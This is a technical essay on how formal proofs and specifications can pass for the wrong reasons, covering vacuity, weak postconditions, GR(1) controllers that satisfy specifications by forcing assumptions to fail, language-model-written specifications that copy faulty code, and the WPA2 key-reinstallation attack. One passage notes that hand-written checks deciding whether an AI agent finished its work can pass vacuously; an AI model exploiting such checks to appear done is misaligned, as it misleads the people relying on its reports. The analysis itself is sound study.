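Even when a set of requirements is free of conflicts, a proof that a system meets them can succeed for a reason unrelated to whether the system is any good. Engineers are less likely to notice this than a failure, because a model checker that finds a violation returns a trace for them to examine, while one that finds none may report only that the property holds.

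### Contradictory assumptions

Anything follows from a contradiction, so an engineer who assumes two incompatible things can prove any property of any program. Take a controller for a water tank. One file states that the level never exceeds 100 litres. Another, by a colleague who had a bigger tank in mind, states that the level starts at 120. A proof that uses both files has this form:

```
{level ≤ 100 ∧ level = 120}  C  {the valve is shut}
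```

No starting state satisfies the precondition, so the triple holds for every program C. It would also hold if the postcondition were that the valve is open.

The simplest test for contradictory assumptions is to have the prover try to derive "false" from them alone. If it succeeds, the assumptions contradict each other. If it fails, there may still be a contradiction that was too hard for the prover to find, so a concrete state or trace that meets all the assumptions is better evidence that they are consistent. A solver can often find one.

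A proof can be vacuous even when its assumptions are consistent. Suppose the engineer assumes that the level never exceeds 100 litres, and that it eventually exceeds 100 if the inlet jams open. A trace in which the inlet never jams can meet both assumptions, so they are consistent. But together they imply that the inlet never jams. The engineer can therefore prove that an alarm follows every jam, even for a controller that has no alarm.

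### Properties that hold because nothing happens

The alarm property is vacuous. The textbook example of vacuity is G (request → F grant), which means that every request is eventually followed by a grant. It holds in any model where no request occurs, even if the system cannot grant anything. The cause might be a modeling mistake, such as a request signal the engineer forgot to connect.

*Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper about software that runs AI agents, traces the history of the idea. Ilan Beer and colleagues described formulas that pass because their "if" part never becomes true, and gave an efficient way to detect them. Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi then generalized the definition. Under their definition, a formula holds vacuously in a model if it holds and some part of it could be replaced by anything without making the formula false.

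Nobody can try every replacement, but for a part that occurs only once, a single replacement is enough. The tool chooses the one that makes the formula hardest to satisfy:

```
original                   G (request → F grant)
replace grant by false     G (request → F false)    equivalent to  G ¬request
replace request by true    G (true → F grant)       equivalent to  GF grant
```

"F false" can never hold, so the second line means that no request ever occurs. If the model satisfies it, the original property holds vacuously. If not, the model checker returns a counterexample, a trace that contains a request. Because the original property holds in the model, a grant follows that request. Such a trace is a witness, which an engineer can inspect to see how the model satisfies the property when a request occurs.

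The third line means that grants keep coming whatever the clients do. The earlier arbiter that gives each client a grant in turn satisfies this condition, so its response property is vacuous under the general definition. Many users would still be content with that arbiter.

Beer and colleagues at IBM wrote that typically 20% of formulas pass vacuously during the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that a vacuous pass always points to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment. The 20% summarizes one group's experience with hardware on first runs, when set-up mistakes are likely to be most common, though people often cite it as a general rate. "Always" is too strong for the broader definition of vacuity. *Vacuity in practice*, by Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, mentions studies in which engineers did not regard every vacuity as a problem, and the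 arbiter that takes turns is a plausible example of a harmless one. An "if" part that never becomes true is more suspicious, as with the Bosch requirement about braking with the accelerator at 0.

According to *Bounded Loops*, vacuity checking is now a standard step in commercial model checkers, but nothing equivalent exists for the hand-written checks that decide whether an AI agent has finished its work. These checks can also pass vacuously. For example, a script that reports failure only when a test fails will report success on an empty folder, because there are no tests to fail.

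### Specifications that accept wrong answers

A specification can pass a vacuity check and still be too weak. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, discusses a task in which a program must find the common elements of two lists, a and b. GPT-4 wrote a postcondition for it in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. In words, it has two conditions:

```
for every x:   x is in result  →  x is in a and x is in b
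result contains no value twice
```

The first condition rejects a result with a stray number, and the second rejects duplicates. But the empty list meets both conditions for any a and b, as it met the first specification for sorting. The postcondition limits what the result may contain without requiring it to contain anything. Expert reviewers had nevertheless labelled the specification "strong".

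The repair is to make the implication two-way:

```
for every x:   x is in result  ⇔  x is in a and x is in b
```

Now every common element must appear in the result. The second condition is still needed, because the two-way condition alone would accept a list that repeats a common element.

*Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (Lahiri, 2024) found similar gaps in other specifications that reviewers had called strong. One program was supposed to compute the largest difference between any two numbers in a list. Its postcondition required only that no difference exceed the result. For the list 1, 4, 9 the answer is 8, but a program that returned 1,000 would also have passed.

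### Winning by making an assumption false

Synthesis tools usually work from a specification of the form "if the assumptions hold, then the guarantees hold". An implication is true whenever its first part is false. So if the system can influence whether the assumptions hold, it can satisfy the specification by making one of them fail instead of meeting the guarantees.

The user guide for Spectra Tools, which accompany the Spectra specification language, has an example with a robot that moves between stations. Two of its assumptions are:

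```
GF at_station                                       the robot keeps finding a station
G (motor = STOP → (X at_station ↔ at_station))      a stopped robot stays where it is
```

Each assumption is reasonable by itself. Suppose the robot has to keep delivering cargo to stations. Once it is between stations, the controller can stop the motor and never start it again. The robot then stays where it is, by the second assumption, so the first assumption fails and the controller has met its specification without delivering anything.

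Assumptions are well-separated if no system can force the environment to break them from any state it can reach. In *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications*, Maoz and Ringert (2016) examined 79 specifications and called the lack of well-separation "a common problem". They also computed a minimal set of assumptions responsible for it, similar to the cores for unrealizable requirements. In the robot example, the core consists of the two assumptions above.

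Existing tools do produce controllers that satisfy a specification by making its assumption fail. Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, describe a maze three cells wide and two cells high, with walls that force any robot moving between the top and bottom rows to use the middle column. The controlled robot must keep visiting the upper left and lower right corners. A second robot, which belongs to the environment, could block the middle forever, so the specification assumes that it keeps visiting the other two corners. A sensible controller would wait for the other robot to pass and then cross. The synthesis tool slugs instead produced a controller that waits for the other robot to move to the top row, then parks its own robot in the lower left corner for good. The other robot can then never reach that corner, so the assumption fails and the specification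 is satisfied. If the other robot doesn't move at the start, the controller parks its robot in the middle.

*Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* (2014) explains that GR(1) synthesis lets a system break a safety guarantee only after the environment has broken an assumption. The maze robot therefore can't ram the other robot to make an assumption fail later. In this example it fails to make progress instead, because it never visits the upper left corner.

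*Realizability Is Not Enough* (Conner, Luzier and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test for the problem. The tool replaces all the guarantees with an impossible one, "false holds infinitely often", and checks whether the system can still win from some state that the environment can reach. No system can meet the impossible guarantee, so any win must come from forcing an assumption to fail. In the station example, the system wins by stopping the motor between stations.

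The engineer can then repair the assumption:

```
GF (at_station ∨ motor = STOP)
```

In this version, the assumption stays true when the motor stops, so a controller that stops for good still has to deliver the cargo and fails. Another approach is to change the synthesis method. Majumdar and colleagues require that, at every point in a run, the environment can still meet its assumptions about what keeps happening. Their method produces the sensible controller in the maze, and its worst-case running time grows no faster than that of the usual method. Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert (2024) also synthesize systems that leave the environment able to meet its assumptions, in *Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications*.

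These methods help only if people use them. *Using Reactive Synthesis* (Ma'ayan and Maoz, 2023) followed 20 students who wrote 88 specifications in Spectra during a one-semester course. Many discovered that their assumptions were not well-separated only after watching the finished controller for a while. One team had assumed that an engine fault disappears at the same step in which the robot returns to its starting point. But the environment moves first at each step, so it must decide whether the fault persists before it knows where the robot will go. The robot could therefore break the assumption by returning to its starting point. The team fixed this by having the fault disappear one step later.

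A controller can also get stuck in ways the designer didn't intend. Conner and colleagues tried several ways of writing specifications for robots that retry failed actions. One of these could produce controllers that met the specification but entered loops from which the robot could no longer reach its goal. Their software therefore checks each finished controller for such loops and generates robot code only if it finds none.

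### Trying wrong programs and wrong answers

Whereas a vacuity check changes the formula, a mutation check changes the system to see whether it still meets the specification. Suppose a program finds the elements common to two lists by checking each element of list a in order. An engineer changes it to start from the second element and runs the proof again. The proof can still succeed with the one-way postcondition, because everything the program returns is in both lists, but it fails with the two-way postcondition, because the result may lack a's first element even if it is in both lists.

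Some mutants should survive because they behave the same as the original program. If a mutation changes "x + 1" to "1 + x", for example, the specification ought to accept it. Someone therefore has to inspect the survivors to find the ones that reveal a gap in the specification.

Lahiri mutates the answers instead of the program, so the check works before anyone has written a program. It needs a set of test pairs, each with an input i and a correct output o. It also needs some wrong outputs for each input, up to five in his experiments. The two measures are:

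```
soundness       the specification accepts (i, o) for every test pair

completeness    number of wrong outputs that the specification rejects
                ───────────────────────────────────────────────────────
                number of wrong outputs tried
```

A sound specification does not reject right answers, at least on these tests. A complete one rejects wrong answers.

Lahiri's example has a = 3, 4, 5, 6 and b = 5, 7, 4, 10, so the correct output is 4, 5. The table applies four specifications to that output and to five wrong ones I chose. "Anything" is the postcondition "true". "Counted" requires each common value to appear as often as it appears in both lists, so two lists that each contain two 2s would give 2, 2.

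| Output | Anything | One-way | Two-way | Counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 5 (correct) | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| 4 | accepts | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| 5 | accepts | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| 6 | accepts | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| 4, 5, 9 | accepts | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| 4, 4, 5 | accepts | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| Completeness | 0/5 = 0 | 3/5 = 0.6 | 5/5 = 1 | 5/5 = 1 |

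All four are sound on this test. The one-way specification scores 0.6, the same score Lahiri reports. The outputs it wrongly accepts show the engineer what is missing.

The last two columns are identical, although the specifications mean different things. A second test, with the lists 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3, distinguishes them. A user who wants each common value once expects the output 2, but the "counted" specification rejects that output because it requires 2, 2. The specification is therefore unsound when both tests are used, although it would have received full marks on both measures with only the first.

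Contradictory assumptions can also occur in the set-up for a test. The verifier then accepts the correct output and every wrong one, so completeness falls to 0.

### How far to trust the scores

Lahiri could apply his tool to 64 of the 153 specifications in a Dafny dataset. With a few exceptions, the specifications that reviewers had labeled strong scored above 0.66 and those labeled weak scored below it. *Can LLMs Reason About Program Semantics?* (2025) compared a mutation score with human labels for 20 specifications and called the score a reliable measure of completeness, though 20 is a small sample for that conclusion.

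The score depends on which wrong answers someone thought to try. If all five in the table had contained a stray number, the one-way specification would have scored 1. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) describes a weak specification that passed this kind of check. The task was to pick out the odd numbers in a list, and the specification did not require them to stay in their original order. For the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, it would allow 5, 3, 1. Lahiri's mutations for lists only drop or insert an element, so they would never produce the right numbers in the wrong order.

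That paper's own method rejected the specification. Under this method, the verifier must prove the expected output from the specification, which is possible only if the specification allows no other output. This stricter test can reject good specifications. The two-way specification for common elements also allows 5, 4, which Lahiri counts as correct, so a test that required exactly 4, 5 would reject it. Whether order matters depends on what the user wants, which the score can't determine.

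A check can also fail when nothing is wrong with the specification. Lahiri counts an output as rejected when the verifier cannot prove that the specification accepts it, but verifiers sometimes fail to prove true statements. He limits this risk by running the completeness check only when the verifier has already accepted the correct output, since the two proofs should be almost the same. Sometimes the test is wrong. One specification for cubing a number failed the soundness check because somebody had copied the cube of 5 into the test as 25.

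### What the checks cannot find

Each of these checks compares a specification with something else that somebody wrote down: a model, a set of tests, or a set of altered programs. Because none of them compares it with what the user wants, every check can pass when the user forgot a requirement and no test depends on it.

In the study by Ma'ayan and Maoz, every participant reported finding bugs in specifications that were realizable and well-separated. One team, specifying a mode in which the robot should freeze, had written assumptions where it needed guarantees, and neither the realizability check nor the well-separation check detected the mistake. The students found such bugs mostly by watching the controller run in a simulation, and one team noted that some problems appeared only once in many runs.

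A mutation score also cannot reveal that somebody misread the original text. Suppose a medical trial is open to people over 18, and the specification says "age ≥ 18". A tool that makes mutants by altering this formula will try "age ≥ 19" and "age < 18". The specification will reject both, even though it wrongly admits people who are exactly 18.

Maji (2026), in *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, found this problem in a test on real trial criteria. One language model wrote a specification, another wrote a program, and a verifier compared the two. When both models received the same list of facts extracted from the text, the program passed at the first attempt for 50 of 52 documents, and the specifications rejected every mutant. But neither model received the text itself, so the test could not show whether they would interpret it the same way.

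Maji then had each side read the text separately. With the same model in both roles, the program met the specification in 54 of 91 documents, or 59.3%. In another 26.4%, the two sides extracted conflicting conditions on the same quantity, such as different age limits. These figures don't measure how often the sides misread the text, because Maji told one side to follow the wording literally and the other to infer what the doctors meant. But when the two sides set different age limits for the same trial, at least one of them is wrong, and someone has to check the text to find out which.

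## Can language models write the specification?

Maji's experiment reflects a growing practice of asking language models for the program, the proof and the specification. The proof used to take the most work. Kleppmann (2025) reports in *Prediction* that, as of 2009, the seL4 kernel's 8,700 lines of C needed 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years of work. He expects language models to take over this labour within a few years. It doesn't matter if a model writes a nonsensical proof, because a proof checker rejects it and the model tries again.

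Specifications have no such checker. A tool can reject a formula with a syntax error, but it will accept a well-formed formula that doesn't match what the user intended. Kleppmann therefore expects the challenge to move to defining the specification correctly, and Dodds expects much the same. Lahiri goes further and argues that only the user can judge whether a specification is right.

### Two ways to remove duplicates

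Lahiri's example is the request "given a list of integers, remove duplicates". For the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one reader would keep a single copy of each number and answer 1, 2, 3, 4. Another would drop every number that occurs more than once and answer 1, 3, 4. A typical language model writes a program for the first reading, and a user who meant the second may not notice.

Lahiri shows how to state the second reading precisely. In words, his postcondition is:

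```
every number in the result occurs exactly once in the input
every number that occurs exactly once in the input is in the result
```

This specification for removing duplicates rejects 1, 2, 3, 4 because 2 occurs twice in the input. But it accepts 1, 1, 3, 4 because neither condition limits how often a number may appear in the result, so a program could add a duplicate and still meet the specification.

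These are different kinds of problem. The extra 1 is a slip in the formula that a better model could avoid, but even a model that never made such slips could not determine which of the two lists the user wanted.

One solution is to ask the user what the program should do. Lahiri and his colleagues built TiCoder, in which a language model writes several candidate programs and some tests. TiCoder looks for inputs on which the candidates disagree, shows the user a proposed output for one of them, and discards the candidates that don't fit the reply. In the duplicates example, one question about the correct output for the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 would be enough.

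In a study, 15 professional developers judged the correctness of AI-generated code accurately 40% of the time without TiCoder and 84% with it. Their mental workload also fell. The study was small and used benchmark problems, and Lahiri's account doesn't name the model. TiCoder depends on the candidate programs behaving differently. If every program the model writes keeps one copy of each number, the user never sees a question about repeated numbers.

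### Scores on benchmark problems

An early test used Defects4J, a collection of hundreds of real bugs from large Java projects. Lahiri reports that postconditions written by language models caught one bug in eight. Daikon, an older tool that infers properties from a program's runs, had missed some of these bugs. GPT-4 wrote better postconditions than GPT-3.5 or CodeLlama, but all three models are now several generations old.

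Newer benchmarks score the specification separately from the code and the proof. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *VeriContest*, gave ten models 1,006 programming-contest problems to solve in Rust, with Verus as the verifier. A specification counted as right if it allowed exactly the permitted inputs, accepted the correct outputs in a set of tests and rejected the wrong ones. For the proof task, the models received a correct specification and correct code. Each model had one attempt, and these are the results for five of them:

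| Model | Specification | Code | Proof | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57.2% | 97.5% | 13.8% | 6.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 27.2% | 95.4% | 12.5% | 3.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.6% | 94.1% | 12.9% | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 12.1% | 92.1% | 5.5% | 1.3% |
| Qwen 3.6 | 0.4% | 82.5% | 4.6% | 0.2% |

These models came out by April 2026, and for all of them except Qwen 3.6 the proof was still harder than the specification. But GPT-5.5 reached 48.5% on a sample of 200 proofs when it was given the verifier's error messages and allowed to try again up to ten times. This is the loop Kleppmann has in mind, and it works because the verifier can check whether a proof is valid.

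The specification scores overstate the problem because they count harmless failures. Of GPT-5.5's failed specifications, 72.3% contained syntax errors, so the verifier rejects them. The dangerous specifications parse but describe the wrong behavior. They make up about 12% of all GPT-5.5's attempts and about 37% of Claude Opus 4.7's.

A better procedure can raise the scores. *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that splits each request into single requirements, has the model write tests for each one, and records which test belongs to which requirement. When a test fails, the model can repair only the clause responsible. With Claude Opus 4.5, the method reached 86.6% on the specification task of VERINA, a set of 189 problems in Lean, a language for writing mathematical statements and machine-checked proofs.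 It beat other methods by up to 31.8 percentage points. But the requirements and the tests both come from the model's reading of the request, so a model that misunderstood "remove duplicates" could write tests for the wrong reading and a specification that passes them.

Benchmark builders make the same mistakes as the models. A coding agent based on GPT-5.3-Codex drafted the reference specifications for all but 91 of the VeriContest problems, and at least two experts reviewed each one. Of the 1,006 specifications, 132 needed correction. Xie and colleagues found 60 of the faults only after the experts' review, by running the postconditions on wrong outputs and finding that some were accepted.

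One of those 60 was for a program that finds the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or returns −1 twice if the number is missing. The specification accepted −9 and −8 as positions. In another problem, the program must find how many large and small burgers would use up a given supply of tomato and cheese slices, and return an empty answer if no combination does. The original specification required that a solution exist whenever the program returned two numbers, but it allowed an empty answer even when a solution existed, so a program that always returned an empty answer would have passed. The reviewers replaced the one-way implication with a two-way one, the same repair that GPT-4's specification for common elements needed.

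### Specifications that copy the code

In practice, a model often sees the program as well as the request, and the program may be wrong. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this situation with 1,403 C programs submitted to programming contests, 500 of them correct and 903 wrong. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v4-pro each wrote a specification from the problem text and the program, without being told whether the program was correct. A verifier then tried to prove that the program met the specification. If the program is wrong and the specification is faithful to the problem, the proof must fail.

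One of their examples shows how a model can go astray. The problem describes a pattern of cells that starts as a single cell and grows at each step by every cell that shares a side with it, which gives 1, 5, 13 and so on. The program returns 2 × n × (n − 1) + 1, which is correct. When GPT-5.5 saw only the code, it wrote this postcondition:

```
result = 2 × n × (n − 1) + 1
```

The verifier proved this specification at once because it repeats what the program does. If the programmer had typed "+ 2" by mistake, a specification copied from the program would also have contained "+ 2", and the verifier would have proved it just as easily. When GPT-5.5 was also given the problem text, it defined the count step by step, as the text does. That specification would have exposed the mistake, but the verifier couldn't prove that the correct program meets it, because the proof needs induction.

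Across the three models, adding the problem text to a correct program lowered the share of successful proofs from 22.7% to 18.5%. Judging a model by how many of its specifications verify therefore favors showing it only the program, the setting in which it copies the code.

These are the results when the models had both the text and the program:

| Model | Correct programs verified (of 500) | Wrong programs verified (of 903) | Wrong programs with a faithful specification |
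|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 126 | 33 | 235 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 73 | 83 | 222 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 78 | 69 | 219 |

With GPT-5.5's specifications, a user would have seen 159 programs marked as verified, of which 33, or about one in five, were wrong. Only 33 of the 903 wrong programs passed, but few correct programs passed either. With GPT-5.4-mini's specifications, more than half of the programs marked as verified were wrong. These shares would be lower in a collection with a smaller proportion of wrong programs, because this one has almost two for every correct one.

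In 27 of GPT-5.5's 33 cases, the specification followed the faulty code, and in the other six it was too weak to expose the fault. Wang and colleagues sorted the specifications with an automatic method whose results agreed only moderately with human judgments. The method could not classify 303 of GPT-5.5's specifications, so the model may have written more than 235 faithful ones. The models might also have done better with extended reasoning, which the researchers turned off.

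They tried to keep the code from influencing the specification by having the model work out the expected behaviour from the text alone before it saw the program. The model then revised its specification over several rounds, using the verifier's feedback. The share of wrong programs with a faithful specification rose from 25% to 29% overall, but for GPT-5.5, revision lowered the number slightly, from 256 to 251. A proof can fail because either the program or the specification is wrong, and a model that can revise only the specification will sometimes make a correct one wrong.

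### Wrongly formalized mathematics

Even a simple mathematical statement can go wrong on its way into a formal language. Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Type-checking*, found an example in CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 Lean problems. The task is to compute the area of a triangle from the length of a side, a, and the height, h. With r for the result, the author of the reference specification evidently meant the first of these formulas but wrote the second:

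```
intended    (a = 0 → r = 0) ∧ (a ≠ 0 → 2r/a = h)
written      a = 0 → (r = 0 ∧ (a ≠ 0 → 2r/a = h))
```

The author left out the brackets around the first implication. Lean groups "and" more tightly than "implies", so the whole formula is conditional on a = 0, where a is the side. With a side of 2 and a height of 3, the area should be 3, but the formula is true for any result r because a is not 0. Nair and colleagues point out that 999 would pass.

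When a is 0, the part about the height is automatically true, because it applies only if a is not 0. The whole formula then reduces to the claim that a triangle with a side of length zero has no area. A program that returns 0 for every triangle meets this specification. An AI prover could prove that in a few lines, and Lean would rightly accept the proof.

Nair and colleagues found the fault by reading the formula. The vacuity check from the previous section would also have found it, because replacing "2r/a = h" with "false" leaves the meaning unchanged.

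On the same task, GPT-5.6 Sol, the model tested, wrote that the result must be a × h / 2 whenever a and h are not negative. This is correct but not equivalent to the reference, so a benchmark that required equivalence would mark it wrong.

A second CLEVER specification, for adding two integers, appears in the paper in this form:

```
there is a number r such that (program(x, y) = r  →  r − x − y = 0)
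```

Any program satisfies this formula. Suppose a program answers 7 for 2 + 2. If we choose r = 8, the "if" part is false because the program didn't return 8, so the implication is true. Nair and colleagues treat the formula as another way of saying that the program returns x + y, which would be correct if the arrow were "and". Their software looked for a proof that the formula and the model's were equivalent and found none. They called that result inconclusive, but no such proof exists for the formulas as printed.

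They also wrote a faulty specification on purpose, to see whether the usual tests would catch it. Its precondition excluded every input the program was supposed to handle, so any program would satisfy it, as with the water tank. It still got full marks, because its postcondition accepted every correct output and rejected every wrong one, and tests of the outputs alone cannot detect a faulty precondition.

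The study does not show how often GPT-5.6 Sol makes such mistakes. On VERINA, the testing software recorded 469 specifications as not passing, but 357 of those records contained errors from the software itself.

### When the code and the specification share a misreading

*Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026) sets a task in which a model writes a specification and then code to fit it. This order prevents the specification from copying faulty code, but if the model misinterprets the request, both can contain the same mistake. For example, a model that wrongly interprets "remove duplicates" as keeping one copy of each number can write a specification and code that both do this, then prove them consistent.

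In *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?*, Dubray (2026) describes a shared misreading in software that handles real payments at his restaurant. Claude models had written the payment code. He asked seven models, four from Anthropic and three from Mistral, to specify it from the source code, in three formats with five attempts at each. He then replayed 101 recorded steps of the software and checked whether each specification predicted the outcome.

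The best model, Claude Fable 5, got every step right in all 15 attempts. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 95.8% in the simplest format, a function that takes the current state and an action and returns the next state. It scored zero in the most elaborate format because it imitated the style of the source code and its specifications never ran.

These scores measure agreement with the code, so a specification with a perfect score would reproduce the code's mistakes. The recorded steps came from an emulator, a program that stood in for the payment company's servers. Dubray's code and the emulator had the same error.

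Each payment request carries a key, so that a repeated request doesn't charge the customer twice. When the payment company receives a duplicate, it rejects the request and identifies the existing payment. The code looked for that payment's identifier in the field where the emulator put it. The real service puts it in a link and in the text of the error message, so the part of the code that recovers from duplicates could never run against that service. Runs against the emulator exposed other faults in the code but not this one, because the emulator contained the same mistake. Dubray found it with a single experiment on the company's test server. The effect was fairly mild, since the payment would wait for verification instead of being recorded immediately.

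Dubray audited his own system, and Claude models also carried out the audit, so somebody else should repeat the study before anyone relies on the scores. The mismatch with the payment service is easier to trust because he has the server's reply.

Asking the same model several times is a poor way to catch a misreading. One rule in the payment code treats a payment for less than the full amount as declined. Mistral's largest model left this rule out in all five attempts in the simplest format and again in a different specification language, so a majority vote among its answers would have kept the error.

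*LM2Alloy* (2026) proposes a more useful comparison. GPT-4o writes one specification from a project's documentation and another from its code, in separate conversations, and engineers treat differences between the two as a warning. This could expose a program that departs from its documentation, but it would miss a mistake that appears in both the documentation and the code, or one that the model makes whichever text it reads.

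### Is the risk manageable?

Kleppmann says subtleties may get lost when AI translates between formal and natural language, but thinks this "seems like a manageable risk". He adds that writing a specification is much easier than writing a proof by hand. *The Specification Spectrum*, an undated essay, is less optimistic. It says that a complete formal specification of a messy real-world application is often longer and harder to write than the application itself. The two claims are compatible because Kleppmann compares the specification with the proof, while the essay compares it with the program. The essay's sample property for sorting checks only that the output is in order, which is a common mistake.

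For slips in translation, the evidence partly supports Kleppmann. Testing the specifications against a few wrong answers would have caught the triangle that may have any area, the position −9 and the program that never makes a burger. Xie and colleagues found 60 faults this way. But the risk is manageable only if people do such checks. Kleppmann looks forward to a time when nobody bothers to look at AI-generated code, which would make the specification the last place where a person could notice a mistake. Wang and colleagues' results suggest what would happen if nobody checked the specification either.

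Lahiri is right that better translation cannot resolve an ambiguous request. The user has to indicate which meaning they intended, and the TiCoder study suggests that a few concrete examples can be enough. This works best for small functions, where a user can quickly see whether 1, 3, 4 is the right answer. Settling the meaning is harder when the client has never thought about the situation, as Dodds often found.

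But a specification also depends on facts that the user does not decide. Dubray knew that he wanted to charge each customer once and record the payment, but he could not work out from this where the payment company puts an identifier in its error messages. In Jackson's terms, the mistake about the identifier's location was a false domain assumption, and the only way to discover it was to send a request to the company's server.

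## What happens when a model leaves out something that matters?

Dubray's emulator misled him because it contained a mistake, but a model can also mislead by leaving something out. Every model leaves out almost everything about the real system, usually without harm. For example, a proof about a lift controller can ignore the colour of the doors. An omission becomes a problem when the property people need depends on behaviour that the model doesn't include, because the proof can still succeed without showing where the gap is.

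The best-known case is WPA2, for many years the usual way to encrypt Wi-Fi traffic. Researchers had proved its two main parts secure, but in 2017 two other researchers showed how to read traffic that WPA2 was supposed to protect.

### How WPA2 protects a connection

A laptop and a router on the same network share a secret, which on a home network they derive from the Wi-Fi password. They use it to agree on a fresh session key in four messages, known as the four-way handshake:

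1. The router sends a random number.
2. The laptop picks its own random number, calculates the session key from the shared secret and both numbers, and sends its number to the router.
3. The router calculates the same key and sends a message that proves it. This message also carries the group key, which protects broadcasts to all devices.
4. The laptop confirms and installs the session key, which means that it starts encrypting with it. The router installs the key when the confirmation arrives.

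An encryption protocol then takes over. For each packet, it combines the session key with a packet number to produce a string of random-looking bits, the keystream, and combines that with the data bit by bit. (The operation, written ⊕, gives 1 when two bits differ and 0 when they match.) The packet number goes up by one each time. Cryptographers call such a number a nonce, short for "number used once", and the name is also a condition of safe use. If the laptop encrypts packets p1 and p2 with the same key and the same number, both get the same keystream k:

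```
c1 = p1 ⊕ k
c2 = p2 ⊕ k
c1 ⊕ c2 = p1 ⊕ p2
```

The keystream cancels out. An eavesdropper who can guess p1 can now calculate p2 without knowing the key.

### Two proofs with a gap between them

The handshake proof came from He, Sundararajan and colleagues (2005), in *A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS*. 802.11i is the part of the Wi-Fi standard that defines WPA2. They proved each section of the protocol separately. For the handshake, they showed that the session key stays secret and that the laptop and the router can each be sure who the other is, even if an attacker tampers with messages or replays old ones.

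Other cryptographers had proved that the encryption is secure as long as no nonce repeats under the same key. This condition is a domain assumption of the encryption proof. In WPA2, whether it holds depends on the handshake, which supplies the encryption protocol with keys and resets its packet counter. The handshake proof did not cover the counter, so neither proof established that the assumption was true.

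Vanhoef and Piessens showed in *Key Reinstallation Attacks* that a laptop can reuse packet numbers under the same key. Radio messages often get lost, so a router that doesn't receive message 4 sends message 3 again. Under the standard, the laptop accepts the repeat and reinstalls the same key, which resets the packet number to its starting value. A laptop that had sent packets 1 and 2 would then send another packet 1 under the same key. An attacker can cause this by blocking message 4, without knowing the password.

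With the most common encryption protocol, the attacker could decrypt packets and replay old ones. With two others, the attacker could also forge new ones. In a summary that shares the paper's title, Vanhoef calls the idea "rather trivial in hindsight", although it came 12 years after the proof.

He also explains that the attack violates neither of the properties proved for the handshake. The attacker never learns the session key and cannot impersonate the laptop or the router. Users also needed their traffic to be unreadable to anyone nearby, and a secret key does not ensure that if the laptop misuses it.

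Some Linux and Android devices showed this in an extreme form. When message 3 arrived again, they installed an all-zero key. Vanhoef traces the fault to a remark in the standard that suggests clearing parts of the key from memory after installing it. The key from the handshake was still secret, as the theorem guaranteed, but the devices were no longer encrypting with it.

Checking the software against the standard would not have helped, because a laptop that reinstalled its key would still have passed. The check would instead have flagged Windows and iOS 10 for ignoring repeated copies of message 3, a violation that protected them from this attack, though not from a similar one on the group key.

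### Two separate omissions

According to Vanhoef, the first omission was in the handshake proofs, which did not model when a device should install the key. The standard was vague on this point. The original amendment's pseudocode described how to process certain messages, but not when. A later amendment included a state machine for the laptop, and it explicitly lets a repeated message 3 lead back to the step that installs the key.

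The second omission is how the parts connect. In the blog post *Falling through the KRACKs*, the cryptographer Matthew Green points out that apparently nobody had looked closely at the handshake and the encryption together, though people had done so for each separately.

Repairing only one of these omissions would have left the attack hidden. Here are the four possible combinations:

| Can the modelled laptop install a key twice? | Does the model include packet numbers and the harm from reusing them? | What an analysis finds |
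|---|---|---|
| no | no | no fault |
| yes | no | a second installation, but the key stays secret, so no property fails |
| no | yes | packet numbers that only go up, so no fault |
| yes | yes | the attack |

Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, found three simplifications in the 2005 proof, any one of which would have hidden the attack. The proof did not consider the properties of the encryption. It modelled a counter for the group key but none of the others. It also treated each part of the protocol as a fixed sequence of messages, without the transitions that let a device go back and reset a counter.

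Galois' *Formal Methods and the KRACK Vulnerability*, a post published the same week as the attack, defends the earlier work. It argues that the attack does not invalidate the proofs, because the behaviour where it occurs was intentionally left out of them. This is right for session-key secrecy and authentication. The post also claims that the models matched the standard as far as anyone knew at the time, but that claim has held up less well. According to Cremers and colleagues, the 2005 proof relied on an invariant that the group-key counter only increases, which is false for devices that follow the standard.

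Galois also criticizes researchers who announce that they have "proved this protocol secure" when their theorem is narrower. The 2005 paper has "correctness proof" in its title, and its abstract states that the proof holds for a variety of failure recovery strategies. A network engineer could easily have read that as covering lost messages.

### Correcting the model

Vanhoef and Piessens proposed countermeasures along with the attack but supported them only with informal arguments. The IEEE standards body adopted a slightly different countermeasure. A year later, Vanhoef and Piessens bypassed it in *Release the Kraken* (2018) by using Wi-Fi's power-saving mode. A sleeping laptop misses changes to the group key, so the router sends it the current key when it wakes. The attacker lets the laptop install a new group key, then uses a delayed wake-up message to make it return to an older one. A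 rule that only stops a device from reinstalling its current key does not prevent this. Vanhoef and Piessens concluded that formally modelling the standard would help.

Cremers and colleagues built such a model for Tamarin, a tool that searches for proofs and attacks on security protocols. In Tamarin, the attacker controls the whole network and can read, block, alter and send messages. The model covers the four-way handshake, the separate handshake that distributes new group keys, the power-saving mode and the encryption. Devices can repeat messages wherever the standard allows, and can run any number of sessions at once.

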